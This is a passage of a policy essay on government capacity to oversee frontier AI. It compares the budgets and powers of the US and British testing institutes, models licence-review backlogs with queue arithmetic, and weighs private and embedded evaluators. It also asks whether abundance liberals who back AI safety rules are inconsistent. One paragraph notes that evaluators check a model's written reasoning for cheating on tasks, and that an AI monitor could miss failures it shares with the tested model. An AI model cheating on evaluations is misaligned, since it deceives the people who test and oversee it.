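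Pahlka also thinks that buying technology from contractors has left agencies ignorant of their own operations. In the summer of 2020 she worked with California's unemployment department, which had 5,000 employees. A few of them understood parts of its computer systems, but nobody understood how the parts worked together. The department had been preparing a tender for a replacement system for eleven years, and many more employees understood the tender than the existing systems.

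Her proposals for AI concern government's own use of it. She accepts that this use needs limits but expects nervous officials to apply them too strictly. Biden's order on AI called for public consultation, and she says federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, by which time the AI would be long out of date. She wants lawmakers to ask an agency what is stopping it from doing its job and then remove the obstacle, for example by giving it a fund it can spend flexibly. She would tell civil servants explicitly to use their judgement. She would also hire more people who understand a public service well enough to see where AI could improve it, since most agencies need to use models rather than build them.

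When a government tests a frontier model, it is itself using AI. It has to hire people like Cable, buy computing power and run unfamiliar software on official machines. If each of those steps needs a dozen approvals, a six-week test could take a year to begin. Pahlka's work therefore helps more with setting up an AI regulator than with deciding what it should demand, and none of this is an argument for licensing AI companies.

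### What the American and British institutes can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called CAISSI. The new name includes "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests and helping industry write voluntary standards. The description mentions no power to demand a model or block one.

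ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 in total, including a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. At that rate, $10 million would employ 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing power. The center would have to use special rules to pay senior researchers more than that salary, because AI companies offer them several times as much.

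IFP calculates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The White House has asked Congress to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, close to that minimum (NIST, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His bill to make the centre permanent in law passed the House science committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but it does not appear to have passed Congress.

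The centre had problems besides money in 2026. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Trump's June order gave the classified test of hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

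Britain's AI Security Institute is much stronger. It lists £66 million in yearly funding, over 100 technical staff and priority access to more than £1 billion of computing resources. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but modest for the industry. In October the government promised it another £120 million, nearly two years of its existing budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

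| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Technical staff | The budget would cover about 28 | Over 100 |
| Technical pay | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary scale | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 |
| Access to unreleased models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
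| Changes in 2026 | New name, two directors gone, classified hacking test given to other agencies | £120 million more, but reports of lost access |

The British institute still depends on companies' goodwill. It tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and its results drew interest from other governments, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). By September, Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to the Financial Times, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister about it in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, which made it the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

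So Britain built a capable testing body but gave it no right to test models. More money would help the American centre a great deal, but the centre would still lack that right. A legal right of access would solve this problem, and it need not include the power to block a release.

### How a licence becomes a queue

Suppose Congress does go further and forbids companies to release a frontier model without a licence. The new agency has 20 reviewers in teams of four, and each review takes six weeks. The five teams can complete about 43 reviews a year:

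$$\frac{20}{4} \times \frac{52}{6} \approx 43$$

If companies submit 60 models a year, the backlog grows by 17 every year. A company that applies at the end of the first year waits about 20 weeks for its review to begin. At the end of the third year, 50 models are waiting and the delay is 60 weeks, plus six for the review. A developer that replaces its best model every six months would have done so twice before the review ended. The licence has then become close to a ban, even though the agency has refused no applications and its staff have not worked slowly.

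Seven teams, or 28 reviewers, could just about handle 60 models a year if the models arrived at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait that eventually approaches nine months, because teams that are busy 99 per cent of the time have little spare time to clear a backlog. An eighth team would cut the average wait to under two weeks, but reviewers would then be idle about an eighth of the time. A budget committee might well see this as waste and cut the eighth team, but a legislature that wants quick decisions has to accept some idle time.

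### Deadlines, defaults, thresholds and surges

A deadline is the simplest protection against long waits for review, but it doesn't give the agency more reviewers. An agency that has eight weeks to decide and isn't ready may refuse approval, or ask the company for more information and pause the deadline until it arrives. A deadline works best if the law limits those requests and makes the agency publish how often it misses the deadline.

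The FDA already uses approval by default for a drug's first human trials. It protects developers, but in the example, 17 of the 60 models would be released each year without a review. If one of the 60 were dangerous and the agency reviewed them in order, the chance of missing it would be about 28 per cent. Companies could also swamp the agency with minor versions before submitting the model they were worried about. The agency could lower the risk by sorting the files first. A sensible law might allow default approval only when neither the developer's tests nor an outside evaluator's had found a dangerous ability, and require the agency to decide on the rest.

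Narrower coverage would do more than either. Sixty submissions a year is plausible if every new version counts, since five developers each releasing a version a month would produce that many. If only major new models counted, there might be ten. The five teams would then have two reviews each and could spend the rest of the year improving their tests. But a dangerous model could fall outside the definition. A company could call a major model a minor update or train just below a computing threshold, and Newsom's complaint that small specialised models can also be dangerous would apply.

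An agency can also borrow staff. IFP mentions temporary assignments from universities and other agencies, though it considers them piecemeal. Clearing the 50-model backlog within a year, while keeping up with 60 new models, would take 13 teams, or 52 reviewers. Most of the extra people could leave afterwards, but the agency would lose what they had learned. Recruits who need little training are also likely to come from the companies under review.

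A narrow threshold with one spare team would probably avoid most of the delay in the example.

### Private reviewers with public licences

Government could also delegate reviews to private organisations. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public body would license private organisations to set standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A private body could withdraw its certificate from a developer that broke the rules. Government could withdraw a negligent private body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose the protection.

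Ball's plan has attractions for someone who accepts the vetocracy critique, because nobody needs permission to release a model, and private verifiers can pay market salaries and change a test without years of rulemaking. But developers would choose their own verifier, so a lenient one could win the most customers. The government's power to revoke a verifier's licence is meant to prevent that, but it might hesitate to use a penalty that would expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once. Shavell's objection to letting compliance shield a company from lawsuits also applies.

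Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the outcomes it wanted, and developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. This would stop developers from opting out, but they would still be paying their own inspectors.

Aviation shows how delegated oversight can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Licensed AI verifiers would at least work outside the developer. A hybrid system reduces the number of public experts needed, but government would still need enough of them to notice a bad review.

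### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

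This arrangement is quick, and it gives six people at one company better access than a government institute may have. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Limits on publication also matter, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of the company's AI research showed. Delaying publication until after the model's release could be just as serious. Without delaying releases, a law could fix some of these problems by guaranteeing access, letting a public official read the full report, and making the company justify each redaction to that official.

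### If capacity comes too late

Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, said she worries about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions" that have to respond (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). Amodei worried in June that governments' early actions were at least a year behind. Events in the United States support their concern. According to IFP, CISA, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic announced it. The White House drew up its budget request for the testing centre before the model came out.

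Britain is a more encouraging example. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and less than two and a half years later it was testing one of the most capable models in the world. A government can evidently hire good people quickly when it pays them properly and its leader cares about the result. Operation Warp Speed also moved quickly, though officials started it only when people were already dying of Covid-19.

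The order in which a government introduces oversight measures matters a lot. If a licensing law takes effect before the agency has staff, officials have to either delay applications or approve them without proper review. Congress could grant the agency a right of access first and start licensing only once the agency had met its deadlines in trial reviews. This is a version of Frazier's sunrise clause, and opponents could block it in the same way, by withholding money for staff. Rules that need very few reviewers, such as incident reporting or Amodei's fixed waiting period, could apply in the meantime.

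AI may help close the gap. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or cheated. Another model could do the first reading. Pahlka expects government to need AI just to keep up with its work, and a regulator that can't get permission to use it would fall further behind. But a tester that relied entirely on AI might miss failures that its model shared with the one being tested.

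### If someone captures or abuses the authority

A strong authority can also do harm. Lindsey recalls that New Deal governments gave public servants a lot of power with little second-guessing. That power made the Hoover Dam and the Tennessee Valley Authority possible, but it also let Robert Moses, a New York official, build roads through people's neighbourhoods. Many of the procedures that abundance writers now complain about were a response to officials like Moses.

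Political control is the more immediate worry in Washington. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that the White House is keeping its framework for evaluating frontier models unpublished. If the same office could refuse licences, a company denied one might reasonably wonder whether the reason was a failed test or the president's displeasure.

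In Britain the concern is more about the government's closeness to AI companies. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* discusses the risks, given that he had been accountable for decisions affecting AI companies. A letter published by UK Parliament raises a similar concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who took a global lobbying role. The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. A government that relies on companies for gifts, and whose officials hope to work for them later, has reasons to avoid offending them, though none of this proves that anyone has softened a finding.

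Keeping industry out altogether would not work, because most of the expertise is there. Several of the British institute's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A waiting period before officials can take industry jobs is a better answer, though it makes recruitment harder. Compulsory fees, like the share of costs that New York will charge developers, are safer than gifts because a company can't withdraw them after a bad review.

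Parliament and Congress also need to be able to scrutinise the bodies that oversee AI. In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. In Washington, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that it had told the American centre to stop publishing its test results, and asked it to allow publication where possible. In the letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) noted that the NSA's director now decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.

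The centre still publishes a little. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do things. But Americans can learn little from the centre about the newest American models. Officials have good reason to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but they could publish afterwards, without delaying anyone, which models they tested, how long each test took and whether they objected to the release.

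## Are abundance liberals who support AI safety rules inconsistent?

Critics on the right accuse abundance liberals who want AI safety rules of becoming timid about technology, while critics on the left accuse the movement of being too close to technology companies. Some of these critics allege a contradiction in principle. Others suspect that abundance liberals are making an exception for the one technology they fear. Still others object mostly to the movement's funders and conference speakers. Each charge needs different evidence, but critics often conflate them.

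### Pethokoukis on fear of disruption

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economics at the American Enterprise Institute, addresses his newsletter to "pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers" ("Up Wing" is his term for people who welcome technological progress), so he is defending a label he uses himself. He published *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* on 21 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In its summary, he writes that people across the political spectrum are averse to the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism, and that their calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence "were inevitable".

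Pethokoukis explained his reasoning more fully in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (October 2026). In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, humanity destroys its thinking machines and bans new ones. Pethokoukis sees the same ban in the bill from Sanders and Casar. He prefers Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, in which a mathematician predicts that civilisation will survive a series of crises as long as frightened people don't act rashly. American growth has been slow for two decades, and he thinks people in a slow economy start to believe that anyone else's gain must be their loss. He blames that belief for the rise of populism and dreads another decade of it.

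Abundance writers ought to take this political harm seriously, since they also want people to have more instead of fighting over what there is. But the comparison with Asimov assumes the answer, because his characters can stay calm only when their mathematics predicts a good outcome, and nobody has mathematics like that for AI. Pethokoukis also writes that advanced AI can speed up the economy even without progress towards beyond-human intelligence. If so, a ban that covered only superintelligence would sacrifice less growth than he fears. His case against the actual bill is stronger, because its definition may cover models already on sale.

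The ban is also a poor guide to what abundance liberals want. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) traces the campaign to the party's left and places Sanders further left still. Klein preferred better AI to a pause, and Yglesias's September essay doesn't propose a ban. To support his charge, Pethokoukis would need abundance writers who want the ban and would still want it if they came to think the danger was small.

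Yglesias has a different diagnosis of the whole quarrel. He thinks most AI optimists are really superintelligence sceptics, who have the same arguments about AI that they had about crypto and social media because they expect it to be a similar sort of thing. That seems closer to the truth. A person can welcome every disruption of the past fifty years and still believe that this one could kill everybody. Fear of disruption also does little to explain the people who are causing it. At The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in early October whose guests included executives from leading AI companies, people were discussing a limit on how intelligent a model may be, as Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

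Pethokoukis makes a stronger argument in two earlier pieces. The title of the first, *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), states his position. In the second, *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (August 2026), he complained that the AI safety establishment was already "printing the permission slips". By this argument, abundance liberals who want fewer permission slips for apartments should not want one for AI.

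Abundance liberals would still require some approvals for apartments. Under the "by right" housing rules Thompson wants, a developer still has to get a building permit, and American cities generally don't let anyone move in until an inspector has signed off. He wants to stop officials and neighbours from blocking a building that meets the code. An AI licence granted automatically to any model that passed a published test would work the same way.

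Nobody has written the equivalent of a building code for frontier AI. An agency that started licensing models without one would be using the open-ended discretion that abundance writers condemn in San Francisco's housing approvals. For now, requiring developers to report on safety is more consistent with what these writers want for housing than licensing is, and SB 53 comes fairly close to that approach.

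### Wiener's housing laws and his AI bills

Scott Wiener is the clearest test case because he has written both housing and AI safety laws. He wrote SB 35, which speeds up planning approval for some affordable housing, and SB 10 of 2021, which made it easier for cities to allow small apartment buildings. In 2025, Newsom signed two of Wiener's bills eleven days apart. The first was SB 53, on AI safety, and the second, signed in October, was SB 79, which permits taller apartment buildings near major public transport stops even where local zoning forbids them.

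Wiener has mostly defended the AI bills on their merits. He called SB 1047 "light-touch", and when SB 53 became law he said that the state had a responsibility to support innovation while adding common-sense guardrails. He has also written, about internet regulation, that California handles technology because "Congress won't act". He doesn't mention housing in these remarks, but the last one suggests how his positions on housing and AI fit together. He thinks that cities approve too few homes and that Congress fails to regulate technology, and in both cases he moves the decision to the state. He seems to consistently favor giving decisions to the level of government he expects to act.

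Dean Ball offered a much less friendly explanation in August 2024, shortly before the final votes on SB 1047. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published by the technology outlet Pirate Wires, he calls Wiener an "avowed statist" and attributes his position to effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many of its members fear AI. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047 and, according to Ball, drafted it "in all but name". Open Philanthropy had also given about $5 million to pro-housing groups. Of this, $500,000 had gone to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored SB 10.

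One donor helped both of Wiener's causes, but that doesn't show that the money changed his mind. The grants went to organisations rather than to him, and some of Ball's own evidence suggests the opposite. He quotes Nathan Calvin, then the center's policy counsel, as saying that it had set up a lobbying arm after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers", including Wiener. To support the charge, Ball would need evidence such as a change in Wiener's position after a grant, or a clause he accepted against his own stated views.

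Overlap between abundance liberals and supporters of AI safety rules is weak evidence that the two positions are inconsistent. If people in the same circle independently concluded that apartments need less review and frontier AI needs more, then at least some people find the two views compatible.

Ball has a better point about discretion. He objects that SB 1047 would have let unelected officials write "nebulous" guidelines, which does conflict with Wiener's housing work. SB 35 speeds up housing approvals by replacing officials' judgement with written standards, so developers can tell in advance whether a project will pass. Wiener would surely oppose a housing law that let cities reject "unreasonable" projects, but SB 1047 would have required AI developers to avoid an "unreasonable risk" and left a judge to decide later whether they had.

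SB 53, the bill Wiener passed in 2025, mostly fixed this by giving companies specific duties and deadlines, and it overrides local rules much as SB 35 does. The charge of contradiction therefore has some merit against his 2024 bill but very little against SB 53. He made the change after a veto and another year of argument with the industry, so it is hard to know whether consistency with his housing laws influenced him.

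### Donors, sponsors and speakers

In early 2026, The New Republic published *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* by Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government. The essay criticises the abundance movement for helping the AI industry too much. It therefore applies only indirectly to abundance liberals who want safety rules, by suggesting that they are outnumbered in the movement or that its leaders won't fight the companies when it matters.

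Some of the evidence is substantial. After *Abundance* came out, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) announced a $120 million fund for the movement's ideas, half of it from Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. The Abundance 2025 conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing. Two technology trade associations sponsored it, and the speakers included Ball and Nvidia's director of infrastructure policy. Inclusive Abundance, which organises the movement's groups, named AI as one of five core policy areas and left out public transport, though it promised to add transport in 2026.

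According to the Revolving Door Project's *Don’t Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), Marshall Kosloff told a panel that Klein had written his part of the book to bring progressives and Silicon Valley back together, and Thompson nodded emphatically.

Yet Gyauch-Lewis concedes that nothing "inherent to abundance thought" requires anyone to promote AI, and credits Thompson and The Argument with publishing criticism of the technology. Kosloff, who emceed the 2025 conference, has recalled answering "We want nothing to do with that" when someone asked him for the abundance position on AI.

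Jerusalem Demsas of The Argument replied that critics like Gyauch-Lewis can't believe anyone sincerely cares about the boring regulations that delay housing, transport and clean energy. In *An Argument with The Argument*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) answers that many people do care, and broadly agrees with them about housing, but doubts that so many technology billionaires fund the movement mainly to lower working people's rents. Gyauch-Lewis also challenges abundance writers to explain how neighbours who fight a data centre with hearings and lawsuits differ from neighbours who block apartments.

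Gyauch-Lewis is probably right about the billionaires, but donors' motives are weak evidence about the views of the people they fund. Open Philanthropy's grants, for example, have been used to support two very different accusations. Ball cites them to show that Wiener had fallen under the influence of people who fear AI. Gyauch-Lewis cites them as a tie between abundance and Silicon Valley, because the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz launched Open Philanthropy, and she cites Ball as part of the evidence too. Pethokoukis also argues by association when he points out that the man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the revolt against the machines in *Dune*. This doesn't discredit Yglesias, just as Nvidia's speaker doesn't discredit a tenant in Oakland.

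The association charge would be serious if an abundance group changed its position on an AI bill after a donation, or demanded strict rules for every dangerous product except those its donors sell. The closest example in Gyauch-Lewis's evidence is the Abundance Institute's campaign for Congress to block state regulation of AI. But Chilson, who runs the institute's AI policy, opposes such regulation on openly libertarian grounds, so a donor would have little need to persuade him.

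### Bores and the industry's money

Alex Bores is a weaker test of the supposed contradiction than Wiener, because he became known for an AI law and has no comparable record on building permits. He defended the RAISE Act by arguing that it mostly held AI companies to safety promises they had already made voluntarily. That argument doesn't explain how the act fits with faster building, but the act placed no requirements on people who wanted to build apartments. His experience is better evidence about the charge of closeness to the industry.

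Leading the Future, the political fund that attacked Bores, had about $100 million to promote deregulation in the 2026 elections. The Greek article *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες* (hashmag.gr) calls the fight over his candidacy a $27 million proxy war. The New Republic published *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat* (Janssen, 2026) on 23 June, the day of the primary.

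Bores lost the crowded primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*). Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of the race (Strauss 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). The race shows that a legislator who writes an AI safety law may face very rich opponents, but with so many candidates, the result can't show whether the advertisements decided it, let alone what voters thought of AI safety.

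That is hard to reconcile with the claim that abundance liberals who support safety rules are helping the industry. In fairness to Gyauch-Lewis, AI companies disagree about regulation, and Anthropic has endorsed some of it. A person can therefore be close to one company while another pays for advertisements against him.

The race also split people who use the same label. *FP! Week In Review #38*, an issue of Pethokoukis's newsletter Faster, Please!, included a Financial Times headline in the week's pro-progress news about a "Big Tech critic" losing a House race in New York as the AI lobby flexed its power. The critic was almost certainly Bores.

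### When everyone claims to be the exception

Special pleading is the most awkward charge against abundance liberals who support AI safety rules, because they make the same charge against people who object to new housing. Hardly anyone at a planning meeting opposes housing in general. They say they support it but object to a particular project because the ground may be unsuitable or the street is historic. Abundance writers have learned to discount such objections, yet they ask for an exception for AI.

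The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* compares fear of AI to opposition to nuclear power, which is the most damaging comparison for abundance liberals who support AI safety rules. Campaigners against nuclear power sincerely believed that it was uniquely dangerous. Many abundance writers now think those campaigners did great harm, so the sincerity of people who fear AI does not show that their fears are justified.

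But some dangers really are exceptional, and a little arithmetic shows how to allow for both facts. Suppose that only 2 per cent of the things people call uniquely dangerous deserve the description. Suppose also that the people who make the thing join in the warnings in half of the genuine cases and in 2 per cent of the false alarms. Once the makers do join in, the chance that the danger is genuine is:

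$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34$$

Several heads of AI companies have said something to the effect that their own products may kill people, which apartment developers don't say about their towers. If makers endorsed 10 per cent of false alarms, for publicity or to burden smaller rivals, the chance that an alarm they endorsed was real would fall to about 9 per cent.

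The figures are invented, but the special-pleading objection clearly has some merit, since even 34 per cent is well short of certainty. It doesn't settle the argument, though, because a 9 per cent chance that an AI system is catastrophically dangerous would justify a good deal of testing, even if a 9 per cent chance that a neighbour is right about the shade wouldn't justify holding up a tower for years. The question Thompson put in May, whether AI is a normal technology, is really about which of these comparisons applies.

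How people act once they get what they asked for is better evidence of their sincerity than what they say at the start. Someone who opposes a tower because of earthquakes should be satisfied by a credible engineering report that finds it safe. If they then object to the traffic, the first objection was probably a pretext. An abundance liberal who wants AI models tested for whether they could help someone make biological weapons should accept the release of a model that passes. Finding a new reason to wait would be strong evidence of inconsistency, as would demanding a deadline for housing reviews but none for AI reviews.

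### The most exposed positions

| Position | The charge that threatens it most | What would answer the charge |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Contradiction, because it gives up a source of growth for good | A condition under which the ban would end |
| A licence with no published standard | Contradiction, because it relies on the discretion that abundance writers reject in housing | A test that entitles any model that passes to a licence |
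| Yglesias's "order of operations" | Special pleading, if the steps never end | A list of the steps and what completes each one |
| Klein's fear of ceding control to AI that people can't follow | Special pleading, because no test result would settle it | A list of the decisions that people should keep |
| Overriding state AI laws and putting nothing in their place | Association with the companies that benefit | Support for a capable federal regulator |
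| Disclosure laws such as SB 53 | None of the charges has much force | |

The table omits Smith's worry about engineered viruses because the remedy for that worry is specific: checks on laboratory orders, which legitimate customers can pass in a predictable way. Given what he wrote in 2025, the charge of inconsistency would be stronger if he later called for a general slowdown in AI.

Klein has the hardest position to defend. The model in his October column is safe and does its job well, yet he still isn't sure that people should want it. This is a serious concern about what prosperity is for, but an AI developer could do nothing to satisfy it. Residents who defend the character of their neighbourhood raise the same difficulty. They may be describing a real loss, but abundance writers have been unwilling to let them block an apartment building because of it. Klein has so far expressed only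 unease and hasn't asked for a law that would stop the model. If he did, he would have to explain why his sense of loss should count for more than the residents'.
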